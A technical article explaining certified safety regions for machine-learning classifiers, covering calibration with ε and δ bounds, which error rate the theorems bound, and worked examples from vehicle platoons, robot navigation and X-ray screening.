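# Certifying how often a machine-learning classifier errs inside a safety region

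## What a certified safety region is and where the method came from

A certified safety region is a set of inputs that a machine-learning classifier labels safe, together with a proof, based on held-out data, that unsafe cases seldom fall inside it. Engineers take a trained classifier, move its boundary until few of the known unsafe cases remain on the safe side, and then use statistics to bound how often new unsafe cases will fall there.

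The standard example in this literature is a platoon, a line of vehicles that drive close together and coordinate by radio. The vehicles hold a steady speed and distance until the leader brakes. A classifier must then predict from the conditions at that moment whether two neighbouring vehicles will collide. Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers*, simulated 20,000 such braking events in a program called Plexe. The platoons had between four and nine vehicles, with gaps of 4 to 9 metres and speeds of 10 to 90 km/h. The classifier receives these figures along with the vehicles' masses, the leader's braking force, the delay and packet loss of the radio link, and the controller settings. An event counts as a collision when the gap between neighbours shrinks to a lower limit, for instance 2 metres. Collisions are labelled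 -1 (the unsafe class) and all other events +1 (the safe class).

The classifier can miss a hazard by labeling a collision safe, or raise a false alarm by labeling a harmless event unsafe. A certified safety region limits missed hazards, but this increases false alarms.

### Scores, thresholds and three sets of data

Most classifiers compute a score, then assign a label based on which side of a threshold the score falls. Carlevaro and colleagues set the threshold at zero and treat negative scores as safe. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of the inputs minus a constant. For example, high speed might raise the score and wide spacing might lower it.

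Adding a number ρ to every score has the same effect as moving the threshold. Suppose one braking event scores -0.8 and another -0.3. With ρ = 0, both scores are below zero and the classifier labels both events safe. With ρ = 0.5, only the first stays below zero, and with ρ = 1, neither does. The safety region is the set of inputs that the calibrated classifier labels safe, so it shrinks as ρ grows. An event's boundary value is the ρ that puts it on the boundary, which is 0.8 for the first event and 0.3 for the second. A classifier that can be adjusted through ρ is called a scalable classifier, and any model that produces a score can become one, including a deep neural network.

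The method uses three separate data sets. The training set determines the score, meaning how the inputs are combined, and the platoon study used 3,000 simulated events for this. The calibration set, which consists of labelled cases not used in training, determines ρ. Its size depends on how strict the guarantee must be, and the platoon study used between 1,032 and 10,320 cases. The test set is used to check the finished region independently.

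Training cases cannot also serve as calibration cases. A classifier usually fits the cases it learned from better than new ones, so a threshold set on training data would be too lenient. There are few other restrictions on the training data. They may come from an older vehicle or a cruder simulator, because the proof does not depend on how the score was produced. Carlevaro and colleagues point out that if the score is badly chosen, the guarantee still holds but the region may be too small to be useful.

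The calibration data must meet the much stricter condition of being independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Independent means that the outcome of one case carries no information about the next. A thousand video frames from a single drive fail this condition because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene. Identically distributed means that every case comes from the same source with the same probabilities. Future cases must also come from that source for the guarantee to apply to them, so calibration on dry roads gives no guarantee for icy ones. Whether the condition holds depends on the application. Carlevaro (2023), in *Mathematical Methods for eXplainable and Reliable Machine Learning in Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis from Genoa, accepts it readily for a simulated dynamical system whose equations stay fixed, and on weaker grounds for a network server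 that the researchers had monitored for one week.

A good result on the test set is not enough to certify a classifier's error rate, partly because a test result is one draw from many possible ones. If 1% of all future cases will be missed hazards, an engineer who tests the classifier on 200 cases still has a 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%, chance of seeing none. Statisticians can turn a test result into a proper bound by taking the number of cases into account, but only if the engineer fixed the threshold before looking at them. An engineer who tries twenty thresholds on the same 200 cases and keeps the one with the best result has partly selected for luck. An overall error rate also mixes missed hazards with false alarms, and even the rate of missed hazards can be defined in several ways, depending on whether one divides by all cases, by the unsafe ones or by those inside the region.

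### Two levels of probability

The certificate deals with luck by stating two probabilities, and readers who merge them will misread it. The first is the risk level ε, which concerns future cases. Carlevaro and colleagues define a probabilistic safety region S by the condition

Pr{y = -1 and x ∈ S} ≤ ε,

where x stands for the inputs of a random future case and y for its true label. The quantity on the left is the joint error rate. With ε = 0.05, at most 5 in 100 braking events, in the long run, both end in a collision and carry the label safe.

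The second is the failure probability δ, which is needed because the region depends on which cases the engineer happened to collect for the calibration set. An unlucky set might contain only mild collisions that are easy to recognise, which would put the boundary too far out. The condition above therefore holds with probability at least 1 - δ over the draw of the calibration set. In their two-dimensional demonstration, Carlevaro and colleagues set δ to one in a million. If a million engineers each followed the procedure with their own calibration set, on average at most one would get a region that breaks the bound, and that engineer couldn't tell from the calibration data.

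The risk δ applies once, when the calibration set is drawn. After that, the region either meets the bound or does not, and driving more kilometres does not change that. The risk ε, by contrast, applies to every braking event. With a valid region at ε = 0.01, a fleet that brakes 100,000 times within the conditions of the study may still miss up to 1,000 hazards on average, even if δ is very small.

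Lowering ε also takes far more calibration data than lowering δ. By the sample-size rule that Carlevaro and colleagues use, the number of calibration cases grows in proportion to 1/ε but only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Lowering δ from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles the calibration set, while lowering ε by the same factor would multiply it by a thousand. This is why papers in this field report very small values of δ alongside values of ε that a safety engineer may find uncomfortably large.

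### From tuned spheres to a theorem

The method builds on two earlier ones, one from machine learning and one from control engineering. The first is support vector data description (SVDD), which Tax and Duin published in 2004. It finds the smallest sphere that encloses most cases of one class. A mathematical transformation of the inputs, the kernel, allows the sphere to appear as a curved, irregular outline in the original space. *Reliable AI Through SVDD and Rule Extraction* (Carlevaro and Mongelli, 2021) proposed using such outlines as safety regions, with vehicle platoons as an application. A sphere is convenient because it is closed and its radius can be reduced.

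*A New SVDD Approach to Reliable and Explainable AI*, by Carlevaro and Mongelli, published online in October 2021 and in print in 2022, describes two trial-and-error procedures for reducing the share of unsafe cases inside a region. The first fits a sphere, counts the unsafe test cases inside it, and cuts the radius slightly, repeating the last two steps until their share falls below a chosen threshold. On 400 artificial points, this reduced the share from 52% to 9.5% in 12 rounds. The second fits a new sphere inside the previous region each time. In another artificial example, it reduced the share from 92.5% to 7.9% by the 97th round.

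The two researchers described their aim as "zero statistical error". Carlevaro's thesis explains that this figure is measured on the available data and lacks the certainty of formal logic. The two procedures did not always reach zero, and stopped at 1.1% and 0.8% on a data set about covert traffic hidden in internet address look-ups. Carlevaro also acknowledges that cutting the radius can leave a region with only one or two points in it, and that the repeated fitting may never converge. The more serious problem for certification is that the procedure uses the test set in every round and stops at the first satisfactory result. This turns the test set into a calibration set, and nothing in the procedure corrects for the possibility that the result was lucky. The procedure therefore provides something like an error level ε, but no confidence parameter δ.

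Control engineers had meanwhile worked out how to do the correction, for a different purpose. Luque Sendra's 2014 University of Seville thesis, *On randomized algorithms and their applications in robust optimization*, which Teodoro Alamo co-supervised, studied how many random samples one needs to analyse or design an uncertain control system. Its central tool was the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of a certain number of failures in a certain number of independent trials. A 2018 book chapter by Alamo, Manzano and Camacho contains the result that the later work relies on. If one draws enough independent random numbers from one source and sets aside a few of the largest, then, with confidence 1 - δ, the next number from that source will exceed the largest remaining one with probability at most ε. The result holds however the numbers are distributed.

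A 2019 conference paper by Alamo, Mirasierra, Dabbene and Lorenzen applied this to chance constraints, which are requirements that random disturbances may violate with probability at most ε. The controller settings that satisfy such a requirement form a set, often with an irregular shape that can't be computed exactly. The method was to guess a simple shape for the set and then resize it, a step known as probabilistic scaling. *Computationally efficient stochastic MPC* (2020) applied the technique to controllers that plan ahead under random disturbances and stressed that the initial shape needs no guarantee.

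Mammarella, Mirasierra and colleagues (2021) give the fullest account in *Chance constrained sets approximation*, which the journal Automatica published in 2022. For each fresh random sample, they compute how far the simple shape can grow before it violates the constraint. They sort these growth factors, skip a few of the smallest and scale the shape by the next one. They wanted to reduce computation. For a moderately sized control problem, with ε = 0.05 and δ at one in a million, an older bound from learning theory required 114,530 samples and left more than 1.6 million inequalities for the controller to satisfy. Their formula requires about 2,064 samples in the scaling step, and the designer decides how complicated the shape may be. However, the method certifies whatever shape the designer proposes, so the resulting set will be poor if that shape is badly chosen.

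The 2023 preprint by Carlevaro and colleagues combined the two lines of work. A classifier's boundary replaces the simple shape, and the unsafe cases in the calibration set replace the random disturbances. The procedure sorts the boundary values of the unsafe cases and picks one near the top as ρ. The sample size carried over too, with 2,064 calibration cases in the platoon study at ε = 0.05. The method for spheres now applied to any classifier with a score, with a theorem to support it. IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems published the work in 2025, using "adjustable" instead of "scalable" for the same classifiers.

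### Beside hazard analysis and formal verification

Before certified safety regions, engineers already dealt with machine learning through system-level hazard analysis, asking how a component's failure could lead to harm and what else would prevent it. For example, if the classifier misses a coming collision, does an emergency brake still act in time? Carlevaro and colleagues object that engineers doing such analyses look at the classifier from the outside. An analyst can record that a missed hazard is dangerous but has little information about how often the classifier misses one. A certified region supplies that frequency, with a stated confidence, and gives the engineer a way to lower it.

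They also claim that their guarantee is part of the classifier's design, whereas rival methods add one afterwards. This is hard to accept as stated, because their own calibration also comes after training, and they acknowledge that conformal prediction, an older technique for attaching guarantees to predictions, uses a calibration set in a similar way.

Formal verification sets a more demanding standard. It aims to prove that a system meets a written specification for every input in some range. For neural networks, one version of the task is to list all the input regions in which a stated safety property holds. This is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, and exact methods soon become impractical as networks grow. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* therefore estimates the safe regions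 with a probabilistic guarantee. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, take a similar approach to the related problem of finding the inputs that lead to a given output. Some verification methods, like calibration, therefore give probabilistic guarantees rather than certain ones.

More fundamentally, a verifier checks the classifier against a specification, while calibration checks it against recorded outcomes. A verifier might prove that the network answers "unsafe" whenever the gap is under 5 metres and the speed over 80 km/h, but that proof would hold even if the collisions happened at other gaps and speeds. Calibration can reveal an error that nobody thought to write into a specification, but it controls only an average. A certified region can therefore contain a small pocket of inputs where every braking event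 ends in a collision, provided that events seldom fall there. A verifier could find such a pocket if someone had specified it. Carlevaro's thesis suggests using the methods in sequence, first finding a candidate region from data and then examining it with formal logic.

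## Choosing which error rate to bound

The joint error rate, which defines a probabilistic safety region, is the share of all cases that are missed hazards. An engineer may instead want to know what share of collisions the classifier misses, or how often an event it labels safe ends in a collision. All three rates divide the same number of missed hazards by different totals, so the classifier can miss a fifth of all collisions even when the joint error rate is 1%.

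### Three rates and how to convert them

For a safety region S, the three rates are

joint error rate = Pr{y = -1 and x ∈ S}

miss rate = Pr{x ∈ S | y = -1}

in-region error rate = Pr{y = -1 | x ∈ S}

The vertical bar means "given that". The miss rate looks only at unsafe cases and asks how many lie inside the region, while the in-region error rate looks only at cases inside the region and asks how many are unsafe. A conditional probability is the probability of both events divided by the probability of the condition, which gives the conversions:

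miss rate = joint error rate / Pr{y = -1}

in-region error rate = joint error rate / Pr{x ∈ S}

Both denominators are at most 1, so each conditional rate is at least as large as the joint rate. A bound of ε on the miss rate or on the in-region error rate therefore also bounds the joint rate by ε. A bound of ε on the joint rate, however, bounds a conditional rate only by ε divided by its denominator, which is a weaker bound when the denominator is small.

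Suppose that 5% of braking events are unsafe, that the region holds 60% of all events, and that the joint error rate is 0.01. Out of 10,000 events, the counts are:

| | Inside the region | Outside the region | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Safe | 5,900 | 3,600 | 9,500 |
| Total | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

The classifier misses 100 of the 500 collisions, a miss rate of 20%. Of the 6,000 events it labels safe, 100 end in a collision, an in-region error rate of 1.7%. It also raises 3,600 false alarms.

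Now suppose a poor classifier produces a region with only 200 events (2% of the total), and 100 of them are collisions. The joint error rate is still 1% and the miss rate still 20%, but half of the events inside the region are unsafe. A certificate for ε = 0.01 covers both this region and the larger one.

When hazards are rare, a classifier can meet a bound on the joint error rate without detecting any of them. If the region is the whole input space, the joint error rate equals Pr{y = -1}, the share of unsafe cases. When that share is at most ε, a classifier that labels everything safe meets the bound with a miss rate of 100%. The theorem of Carlevaro and colleagues explicitly allows this. If the calibration set contains fewer than r unsafe cases, where r is the discarding number, the procedure returns the entire input space. With ε = 0.05, δ = 10⁻⁶ and 2,064 calibration cases, r is 52. In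 a platoon where 2% of braking events end in a collision, a calibration set of that size would contain about 41 collisions, and the procedure would most likely label every event safe. The certificate would be correct, because 2% is less than 5%, but the classifier would never warn of a collision.

An empty region also meets the joint bound. Narteni, Carlevaro and colleagues exclude it for this reason in *Ensuring Safe Social Navigation via Explainable Probabilistic and Conformal Safety Regions*. They suggest that an empty region may indicate too little training data, badly chosen settings or classes that cannot be separated.

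Tightening the boundary by increasing ρ only shrinks the region, so the joint error rate and the miss rate can only fall or stay the same, but the in-region error rate can rise. If a larger ρ cuts the region from 6,000 events to 200, and the collisions inside it from 100 to 60, the joint rate falls from 1% to 0.6% and the miss rate from 20% to 12%, but the in-region error rate rises from 1.7% to 30%. An engineer who wants a low in-region error rate therefore can't rely on moving the boundary further in.

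### When unsafe cases become more or less common

The share of unsafe cases often differs between the places where people use a classifier. Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues (2025), in *Exact characterization of ε-Safe Decision Regions for exponential family distributions*, give the example of production lines for electronic circuits. Material and workforce affect how many chips are defective, while good chips still look like good chips and defective ones like defective ones. Under that assumption the miss rate stays constant, because it depends only on what unsafe cases look like. The other two rates move. For the region that holds 6,000 of the 10,000 events above, they change as follows:

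| Share of unsafe cases | Joint error rate | Miss rate | In-region error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 20% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 1% | 20% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 4% | 20% | 7.5% |

An engineer who calibrates on a simulator that produces many collisions, and then deploys on roads where they are rare, will overstate the joint rate. The opposite mistake is the dangerous one, because a joint bound from a fleet with few hazards isn't valid for a fleet with many.

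The same 2025 paper contains a stricter definition of safety than any of the three rates. Its safe region consists of the inputs x at which Pr{y = +1 | x} ≥ 1 - ε, so the chance of an unsafe outcome is at most ε at every input in the region. The in-region error rate is the average of these chances, so it is also at most ε, and so is the joint rate. A low average does not guarantee that every input meets the limit, because collisions can be frequent in a small part of the region.

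Carlevaro and colleagues show exactly how this stricter region depends on the share p of safe cases, for data from common families such as the Gaussian. An input belongs to the region when

ln[f(x | unsafe) / f(x | safe)] ≤ ln[p / (1 - p)] + ln[ε / (1 - ε)],

where f is the probability density of the inputs in each class. The left side fixes the shape of the region, and p and ε only set its size. A region drawn for ε = 0.01 when 95% of cases are safe guarantees only about ε = 0.046 once the safe share drops to 80%. To apply the formula exactly, one has to know both densities. When they are unknown, the researchers approximate the region with a modified support vector machine, a standard type of classifier. A calibration set alone can't certify the condition at every point, since most points have no calibration case on them.

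### Where the papers' wording goes beyond their proofs

Readers who rely on the source papers' prose are likely to misidentify the rate that the guarantee bounds. In their 2023 paper, Carlevaro and colleagues give the formula for the joint probability but describe it in words as the probability of an unsafe case "conditioned to the event" that the case lies in the region, which is the in-region error rate.

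Their proof supports only the joint bound. They assign a number to every calibration case. Safe cases get -1, the lowest possible value, and unsafe cases get a higher number that rises with their boundary value. The 2018 result of Alamo, Manzano and Camacho then implies that a new case's number exceeds the r-th largest of these with probability at most ε. Only an unsafe case inside the region can exceed it. So ε bounds a share of all new cases, and the proof never divides by the probability of landing in the region. The region with 200 events and 100 collisions satisfies their theorem at ε = 0.01 even though it contradicts their sentence.

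*Conformal Predictions for Probabilistically Robust Scalable Machine Learning Classification* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2024) has a similar gap between its abstract and its theorem. The abstract describes a bound on the probability of the wrong label "for points belonging to this set", which again suggests the in-region error rate. The theorem again bounds the joint rate. It relies on the standard guarantee of conformal prediction, a method that gives each new case a set of plausible labels and omits the true label for at most a share ε of all cases. An unsafe case inside the region is one such omission, so these cases make up at most a share ε of all cases.

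In their conclusion, Carlevaro and colleagues say they are still working on a proof that the true label in the region is "safe" with probability at least 1 - ε. If they mean a conditional probability, this is the same claim as an in-region error rate of at most ε, because every case in the region is either safe or unsafe. They would then be describing the same property as both guaranteed and unproved. They hope to prove it using class-conditional conformal prediction, which gives a separate guarantee for each true label. That would bound the miss rate, but the in-region rate would still need a separate argument.

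By March 2025 the conditional reading, previously given in prose, was being written as a formula. In *Safe and Efficient Social Navigation through Explainable Safety Regions*, Toscano-Duran, Gonzalez-Diaz and colleagues (2025) twice write the guarantee as P(y = -1 | x ∈ S) ≤ ε and refer readers to the 2023 paper for the details, but the theorem in that paper does not support this formula.

Toscano-Duran and colleagues simulated groups of 20 robots crossing each other's paths and classified each run as collision-free or not, using measures of how the robots spread out. With ε = 0.1 and conformal calibration, the region contained 84.1% of the safe runs and 16.9% of the unsafe ones, and overall accuracy was 83.7%. These figures imply that about 40% of the test runs had a collision. The joint error rate was therefore about 0.169 × 0.4, or 7%, which is within the 10% bound. The in-region error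 rate was about 12%, so the formula they printed fails on their own test data.

In an earlier study of the same kind of simulated robots, Narteni and colleagues state the joint bound correctly but then check the wrong rate against it, comparing miss rates of 7% and 10% with ε = 0.1. Their result is reassuring, because the joint rate can't exceed the miss rate. But the theorem gives no reason to expect the miss rate to stay within ε elsewhere, so the 16.9% miss rate in the later study doesn't contradict it.

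Inconsistent terms add to the confusion. The navigation papers call a missed hazard a false positive, because they treat "no collision" as the positive class. Carlevaro, Narteni and colleagues (2024), in *A probabilistic scaling approach to conformal predictions in binary image classification*, call the same kind of error a false negative. In a test on chest X-rays with ε = 0.01, they report that at most 1% of pneumonia images still receive the label "normal". That is a claim about the miss rate, but the bound they derive is joint. A table caption in the same paper describes the bounded error as one "on class 0 images", which are the healthy patients. Errors on those images are false alarms, which the method doesn't limit. The safest way to tell which rate a paper bounds is to check whether the formula in its theorem contains "and" (a joint probability) or a vertical bar (a conditional one).

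### Matching the rate to the decision

For a warning system that runs all the time, the joint error rate is usually the right one to bound. A platoon operator wants few braking events to end in a collision without a warning, and multiplying the joint rate by the number of braking events gives the expected number of such collisions. The bound is only informative if ε is well below the share of events that are unsafe. If 5% of events end in a collision, ε = 0.01 means that the system misses at most a fifth of them, while ε = 0.05 allows it to miss all of them.

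For a go/no-go gate, the in-region error rate is the one to bound. For example, a robot might enter a crossing only when the classifier labels the situation safe, and otherwise wait and check again. Only a "go" can lead to harm, so the relevant rate is the share of "go" decisions that are wrong. The joint rate is misleading here because every refusal lowers it. If the robot makes 10,000 checks and 100 of them lead to a wrong "go", the joint rate is 1%. If it also makes 90,000 checks in heavy traffic and refuses every time, the joint rate drops to 0.1%, although its crossings are no safer.

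The designer of a gate must also decide how many rejections the rest of the system can tolerate. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that may withhold an answer. Such classifiers turn many wrong answers into rejections, which the surrounding system may handle more easily. They found that one design suited systems that can tolerate more rejections, while another did better where accuracy came first. A robot that can stop and wait can handle a rejection, but a vehicle already braking at 90 km/h may not be able to.

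In screening, the people at risk are those who have the disease, so the miss rate is the one to limit. If 2% of the people who come for a chest X-ray have pneumonia, a joint bound of 0.01 allows the test to miss half of the pneumonia cases. The in-region error rate is also a poor guide, because a test that declares everyone healthy misses every case but is wrong about only 2% of people. The miss rate also stays the same between a hospital with many pneumonia patients and a clinic with few, as long as the disease looks the same on the images in both places. This condition might not hold, since a clinic may see earlier and milder cases.

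### Which class to protect

The theorems limit only one kind of error, in which the classifier assigns the label +1 to a case whose true label is -1. The engineer decides which class gets which label, and the theorems hold either way. Carlevaro and colleagues advise building the error control around the behaviour one wants to protect, such as avoiding collisions or detecting an attack in progress.

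The cybersecurity example in the 2024 conformal paper shows how easy it is to bound the wrong error rate. The task was to detect tunnels, which are connections that an intruder disguises as ordinary internet address look-ups. Carlevaro and colleagues assigned +1 to "tunnel" and -1 to "no tunnel", so their region is the set of inputs that the classifier reports as attacks, and the bound limits how often harmless traffic ends up there. That guarantee is useful to an administrator who worries about blocking legitimate users, but it doesn't limit missed intrusions. Limiting those requires assigning -1 to tunnels and calibrating again.

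The class labelled -1 should be the one that completes the sentence "the harm occurs when the classifier accepts a case that is really ...". If both kinds of error do serious harm, one certificate is not enough.

### Setting ε and δ

The choice of ε should depend on how much harm the operator can tolerate. Narteni and colleagues chose ε = 0.1 partly to keep the region of usable robot settings large. That is reasonable for a demonstration but not for a safety case, because the size of the region has no bearing on how many collisions are acceptable. If the tolerable ε leaves a region too small to use, the engineer needs a better classifier or a safeguard elsewhere in the system.

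For a joint bound, ε is the tolerable number of missed hazards per case, and a later step translates it into accidents per hour. An engineer who wants a limit m on the miss rate, but has only the joint theorem, can set

ε = m × Pr{y = -1},

using the lowest plausible value for the share of unsafe cases. A guess that is too high makes the resulting limit on the miss rate too optimistic. This route takes a great deal of data. The sample-size rule of Carlevaro and colleagues requires at least (7.47/ε) × ln(1/δ) calibration cases. To limit the miss rate to 1% when 5% of events are unsafe, ε must be 0.0005, which at δ = one in a million requires about 206,400 cases. Some 10,320 of those would be collisions. Applying the same rule to unsafe cases alone, as the procedure for limiting missed hazards does, requires just those 10,320. Where a simulator can produce collisions on demand, this saves most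 of the work.

The corresponding formula for a limit q on the in-region error rate is ε = q × Pr{x ∈ S}, but the engineer must choose ε before knowing the region. An engineer who aims for 1% and expects the region to contain half of all cases would set ε = 0.005. If the calibrated region contains only a tenth of cases, the guarantee weakens to 5%. Lowering ε and recalibrating may shrink the region further, so the new ε may still be too large. Guaranteeing a chosen limit on this rate takes a separate procedure.

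Choosing δ is easier, since a smaller δ requires only a slightly larger calibration set. An organisation that certifies 100 vehicle models with a δ of one in a million each has up to a one in 10,000 chance that at least one region breaks its bound, so it should set δ by dividing its total tolerance for failure by the number of regions it plans to certify. Going far below one in a million is rarely worthwhile, because at that level the bound is more likely to fail because the calibration data do not represent road conditions, which δ does not account for.

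## Moving the boundary until the guarantee holds

Once ε and δ are chosen, the engineer can set the boundary. A theorem gives the maximum number of unsafe calibration cases allowed inside it, based on ε, δ and the size of the calibration set.

### What makes a classifier scalable

Carlevaro and colleagues write the score as a function f(x, ρ) of the input x and the adjustable number ρ. Negative values again mean safe. The classifier is scalable if, for every input x, f(x, ρ) increases continuously with ρ, is negative when ρ is low enough, and is positive when ρ is high enough.

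A continuous function that goes from negative to positive has to cross zero, and one that always increases can cross only once. Each input therefore has exactly one boundary value ρ̄(x), the solution of f(x, ρ̄(x)) = 0. For any ρ below ρ̄(x) the classifier labels x safe, and from ρ̄(x) upward it labels x unsafe. The safety region at a given ρ is

S(ρ) = {x : ρ̄(x) > ρ}.

These regions are nested, with the region for a larger ρ inside the region for a smaller one. Carlevaro's thesis reverses this order at one point, but the formulas there imply the order given here.

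An unsafe case with a high boundary value is a serious mistake by the trained classifier, because it lies deep inside the safe side and ρ has to rise a long way before its label changes. The classifier already labels an unsafe case with a very low boundary value as unsafe.

The continuity condition applies only to ρ, so the score can still jump from one input to the next. For example, a small decision tree sorts inputs into a handful of groups and gives every input in a group the same score. Adding ρ to that score makes the tree scalable, but changing ρ can only move whole groups across the boundary.

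### Four classifiers with a movable boundary

The general method, already used for the braking events, adds ρ to the trained score f̂(x), which is equivalent to moving the threshold from 0 to -ρ. The boundary value, meaning the ρ that puts x on the boundary, is then -f̂(x). Carlevaro's thesis describes this as cutting the score function at different levels.

Four common classifiers take the following forms:

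| Classifier | f(x, ρ) | Boundary value ρ̄(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | w·φ(x) - b + ρ | b - w·φ(x) |
| SVDD | ‖φ(x) - c‖² - R² + ρ | R² - ‖φ(x) - c‖² |
| Logistic regression | 1/2 - 1/(1 + exp(w·φ(x) - b + ρ)) | b - w·φ(x) |
| Neural network | σ(h(x)) - 1/2 + ρ | 1/2 - σ(h(x)) |

Here φ(x) is the input after any kernel transformation. Training determines the weights w and the constant b or, for SVDD, the sphere's centre c and radius R.

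A support vector machine separates the two classes with a flat boundary in the transformed space. Without a transformation, raising ρ slides this boundary parallel to itself towards the safe cases. With a Gaussian kernel, the boundary is curved in the original space, and raising ρ shrinks it.

In SVDD, ρ changes the squared radius from R² to R² - ρ, so a negative ρ enlarges the sphere. A case at distance 2 from the centre of a sphere of radius 3 has the boundary value 9 - 4 = 5. Setting ρ = 5 shrinks the radius to 2, which puts the case on the surface. The region is empty once ρ reaches R².

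Logistic regression estimates the probability that a case is safe and labels it safe when this exceeds one half. Although ρ appears inside the exponential function in the table, the boundary value has the same form as for the support vector machine, as Carlevaro and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper on conformal prediction. Here too, ρ only moves a threshold. With ρ = 2.2, the classifier labels a case safe only if its estimated probability of being safe is above 90%.

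For a neural network, Carlevaro and colleagues use the final output h(x), which the sigmoid function σ converts into an estimated probability that the case is unsafe. A probability of 0.03 gives a boundary value of 0.47. If calibration sets ρ to 0.4, the network labels a case safe only when the probability is below 0.1. This requires no retraining. A network may produce many probabilities so close to zero that a computer rounds their boundary values to the same number. Ranking the cases by -h(x) avoids these ties and preserves the order.

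In all four forms, calibration leaves the order of the cases unchanged. If the trained classifier gives some collision a safer score than most harmless events, the engineer can exclude that collision only by excluding those harmless events too. A better order requires retraining the classifier to produce different scores. For the first three classifiers, Carlevaro and colleagues provide a setting τ between 0 and 1 for this purpose. During training, an error on a safe case has weight 1 - τ and an error on an unsafe case has weight τ, so τ = 0.9 gives errors on unsafe cases nine times as much weight. The guarantee holds for any τ fixed in advance, but trying several values and keeping the best requires a correction to δ.

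The definition also allows ρ to enter f in ways that change the order in which inputs leave the region. Suppose f(x, ρ) = f̂(x) + ρ·t(x), where t(x) is positive and measures how uncertain the score is at x. The boundary value is then -f̂(x)/t(x). When ρ was added without this factor, the two braking events that scored -0.8 and -0.3 had boundary values of 0.8 and 0.3, so the first stayed inside longer. If t(x) is 4 for the first event and 1 for the second, the values become 0.2 and 0.3, and the first event leaves earlier. This version is still a threshold on a single number, ρ̄(x), because S(ρ) always consists of the inputs whose boundary value exceeds ρ.

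### The calibration procedure

The procedure needs one formula from elementary probability. Let B(k; n, ε) be the chance of at most k successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability ε:

B(k; n, ε) = Σ (n choose i) εⁱ (1 - ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, ..., k.

The engineer then proceeds as follows.

1. Choose the number of calibration cases n and the discarding number r so that B(r - 1; n, ε) ≤ δ.
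2. Collect n labelled cases, independently, from the conditions in which the classifier will work.
3. Compute the boundary value of every unsafe case among them.
4. Sort these values from highest to lowest and take the r-th as the calibrated setting ρ_ε. If there are fewer than r unsafe cases, use the whole input space as the safety region.
5. Label a new input safe only if its own boundary value exceeds ρ_ε.

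For example, suppose an engineer accepts a joint error rate of 10% with 95% confidence, so ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and chooses r = 2. With 45 cases, B(1; 45, 0.1) is 0.052, which exceeds δ. With 46 it is 0.048, so 46 cases are enough. Suppose 12 of the 46 braking events end in a collision, and the three highest boundary values among these 12 are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. The second highest sets the boundary, so ρ_ε = 0.6, and only the collision at 0.9 remains inside the region. The classifier will label a new event with a boundary value of 0.7 safe, and one with a value of 0.6 or 0.4 unsafe.

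For step 4, the 2023 paper's definition refers to the "r-smallest" value, but the formulas beneath it take the r-th largest. The formulas are correct, because taking the r-th smallest would leave nearly all the known collisions inside the region. The later paper on images has the correct wording.

Only the number of safe cases affects the result, so the engineer doesn't have to compute their boundary values. The engineer must still count them in n, because the theorem bounds a share of all cases. In the example, leaving out the 34 harmless events would reduce n to 12, and B(1; 12, 0.1) is 0.66, far above the permitted 0.05.

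The engineer must also fix n and r before looking at the results. The binomial formula doesn't allow for adding cases until the region looks large enough, because the sample size then depends on chance. The engineer can always tighten the boundary afterwards, even in response to the calibration data, because this can't raise the joint error rate, but setting ρ below ρ_ε voids the certificate.

### Why the bound holds

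The proof turns the classification problem into a question about a list of numbers. The number assigned to each case, mentioned earlier, is an auxiliary score ψ that Carlevaro and colleagues define as follows:

ψ = -1 for a safe case,

ψ = ρ̄(x) / (1 + |ρ̄(x)|) for an unsafe case.

The fraction maps every boundary value to a number strictly between -1 and 1 and preserves the order. For example, 0.9 becomes 0.47 and -4 becomes -0.8. All the safe cases are therefore tied at the bottom, and every unsafe case lies above them. Nobody can compute the score ψ for a new case before its outcome is known, but it is needed only in the proof.

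The next part is a 2018 result of Alamo, Manzano and Camacho about ranked numbers, given here in its exact form. Let ψ_ε be the r-th largest of n numbers drawn independently from any one distribution. If B(r - 1; n, ε) ≤ δ, then with probability at least 1 - δ over the draw, a further number from the same distribution will exceed ψ_ε with probability at most ε.

To see why, let q be the lowest value that a new number exceeds with probability at most ε. A new number is at least q with probability exactly ε when the distribution is smooth, and possibly more when there are ties. If at least r of the n numbers are at least q, then so is the r-th largest, and a new number exceeds it with probability at most ε. The result can therefore fail only if r - 1 or fewer of the numbers are at least q. Because the numbers are independent and each is at least q with probability ε or more, the chance of this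 is at most B(r - 1; n, ε), which the engineer has kept below δ.

In the example with 46 cases, an average of 4.6 should land in the top tenth of the distribution. The bound can fail only if fewer than two do, which has a probability of 4.8%.

Mammarella and colleagues reach the same result with a longer proof. They treat the choice of a scaling factor as an optimisation problem with n random constraints and apply a general theorem about discarding some of the constraints. For a single unknown, the theorem's bound reduces to the same binomial sum. Their r is the number of discarded samples, which is one less than the r used here.

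Suppose first that the calibration set contains at least r unsafe cases. These all rank above the safe ones, so the r-th largest ψ belongs to an unsafe case, the one whose boundary value is ρ_ε. A new case has a higher ψ exactly when it is unsafe and its boundary value exceeds ρ_ε, which places it inside the region. The joint error rate is the probability of this event, which is at most ε by the result about ψ.

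If the calibration set contains fewer than r unsafe cases, the r-th largest ψ belongs to a safe case and equals -1. A new case has ψ above -1 exactly when it is unsafe, so the result becomes Pr{y = -1} ≤ ε. That probability is the joint error rate of the whole input space, which completes the proof.

The argument does not depend on how many inputs or parameters the classifier has. A network with a billion weights needs no more calibration cases than a straight line, because the calibration data determine only one number, ρ. By contrast, learning-theory bounds that cover every boundary a training algorithm might choose grow with the size of the model.

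### How many calibration cases it takes

For r = 1, the binomial condition is easy to solve. B(0; n, ε) is (1 - ε)ⁿ, the chance that none of n cases falls in the top share ε, and n must be large enough to make this at most δ. For larger r, a computer can quickly find the smallest n, but the papers use a formula.

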